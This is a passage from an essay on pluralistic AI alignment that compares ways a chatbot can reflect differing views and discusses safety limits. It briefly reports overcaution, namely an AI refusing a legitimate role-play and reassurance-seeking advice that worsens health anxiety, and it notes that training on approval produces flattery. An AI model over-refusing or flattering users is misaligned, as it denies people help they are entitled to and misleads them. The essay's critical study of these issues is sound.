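Taylor Sorensen and colleagues proposed an alternative in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). *Position*, the 2026 paper on people's aspirations, summarises the three ways they distinguished for an AI to reflect people's differences. The AI can present a range of reasonable answers, adopt a perspective that someone gives it, or match the spread of views in a population. All three allow for different views, whether or not the developers are value pluralists.

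Sorensen and colleagues call the first form Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window" of opinions that people regard as acceptable in public debate. A chatbot of this kind would tell the tea-drinker that some people need company in the evening and others do better alone. It doesn't have to count how many people hold each view, so it can present a small minority's view beside a more common one. But it leaves out views that someone has judged unreasonable. It could therefore exclude Diderot's dissenters, and it could also miss anyone whose way of life is too unfamiliar for the developers to think of. It also serves people who want a single recommendation less well, although they can ask for one.

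A steerable model lets the tea-drinker say that she values solitude and ask for advice on that basis. This is the most direct reply to the erasure argument, because her preference counts without matching anyone else's. But she has to know what she wants and describe it, and the model has to interpret her description correctly. If she says only that she lives on a kibbutz, it may give her the views of a typical member. Steering also works best for the person typing. If her neighbour asks the model to help him persuade the assembly to ban kettles, it will follow his perspective, and she won't be in the conversation to object.

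The third form, distributional pluralism, matches the model's answers to the spread of opinion. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer advice to be sociable and 30 per cent prefer advice to enjoy being alone. If the chatbot always gives the majority's answer, 70 per cent of people get the advice they prefer. If it gives each answer as often as people prefer it, the figure falls to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent, although the minority now get their preferred advice 30 per cent of the time instead of never. Matching the spread of opinion is useful for predicting a survey, but it is a strange way to advise someone, because whether they get suitable advice depends on luck. People with very rare views would hardly ever get answers that match them.

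### Models for groups

Developers can make the outcome depend less on luck when they know something about the user. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two equally common types of user and two answers. Each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed mixture of the answers has an average value of 0.5. If the model is given each user's type, it can provide the answer that user prefers, which raises the average to 1.

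Their method extends this to overlapping groups, such as older people and people who live alone. It learns one policy from a single comparison per rater, and that policy gives every group the best worst-case guarantee that Gölz and colleagues found for a whole population. When a group's members share a favourite answer, the distortion can approach 1.

They tested the method on simulated choices based on people's ratings of four coffees. On average, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This means the group got about 93 per cent of the benefit of its best fixed choice, instead of 78 per cent. The result is encouraging, but people's tastes in coffee are simpler than their views about how to live, and one person's choice of coffee rarely affects others.

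The promise covers the average member of each group, so someone who differs from her group can still do badly. Developers must also name the groups in advance. A group called "people who need time alone" would help the tea-drinker, but somebody has to think of it, just as somebody had to describe her position that way under Scanlon's test. Developers also need ten times as many raters overall to reach about the same accuracy for a group that makes up one person in 1,000 as for one that makes up one in 100.

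A developer could go further and fit a model to each user. In the PRISM survey, 12 per cent of respondents asked for some kind of customisation, and a few wanted the AI to know what they did online. About 1 per cent rejected personalisation outright. Making it opt-in could satisfy them, but would do little for users who don't know the setting exists.

### Limits that protect other people

*Position* argues that developers shouldn't align AI with aggregated preferences at all. One reason is that people reward answers that agree with them, so training on their approval produces flattery. Another is that many widely held values harm others. The paper cites UNICEF estimates that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30 per cent of adults think physical punishment is necessary. If a father who holds this view can steer a chatbot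 to share it, the chatbot may help him hit his child.

The paper's alternative is a minimum standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which it would also apply to coherent extrapolated volition. An AI held to this standard could write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a satisfied customer. Beyond that, *Position* leaves a good deal of room for difference. An AI should adapt its language and manners to the user, and also its advice where people reasonably disagree, such as on how much family or independence matters. The tea-drinker's evenings are clearly among the differences it allows.

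Critics might call the floor itself a product of Western culture. The paper replies that each part of it is judged by a standard other than popularity, as accuracy is judged by the facts. This reply works well for accuracy but less well for lawfulness. The paper defines lawfulness as applying rules predictably, and officials can apply a cruel law predictably.

The floor also protects the child less than the paper's examples suggest. More than 130 jurisdictions allow parents to hit children at home. A chatbot could truthfully tell the father that hitting is harmful and then, if he insisted, give him competent and lawful help. *Position* says that separate safety limits on lawful but harmful requests should remain, and it is those limits that protect the child.

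They have a better justification than any list of human values. The child didn't choose the chatbot's settings and can't object to the answer, but she will suffer if her father acts on it. A developer can refuse to help him for that reason, without claiming that people are gentle by nature or that he secretly wants to be gentle. Harsanyi also excluded malice because of the harm to others. The refusal doesn't depend on how many parents agree with the father, so it should hold under all three forms of pluralism.

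Limits that protect users from themselves are harder to defend, because a rule that suits most people can hurt some of the people it is meant to help. Guo and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Position*, argue that "better safe than sorry" is a bad rule for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder or severe health anxiety. If a chatbot tells such a person to keep checking a harmless symptom, it may make the illness worse. They asked three chatbots 21 questions, drawing on the experience of two authors who have or had the disorder. The test is too small to show how often this happens, but it illustrates the problem.

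PRISM respondents disagreed about safety limits too. One described an AI refusing to help with a role-play about coming out to a transphobic parent, and others wanted limits that users could override after a warning. An override would suit the tea-drinker if a chatbot kept telling her that solitude was bad for her health. It wouldn't suit the father, because his child would bear the consequences if he ignored the warning.
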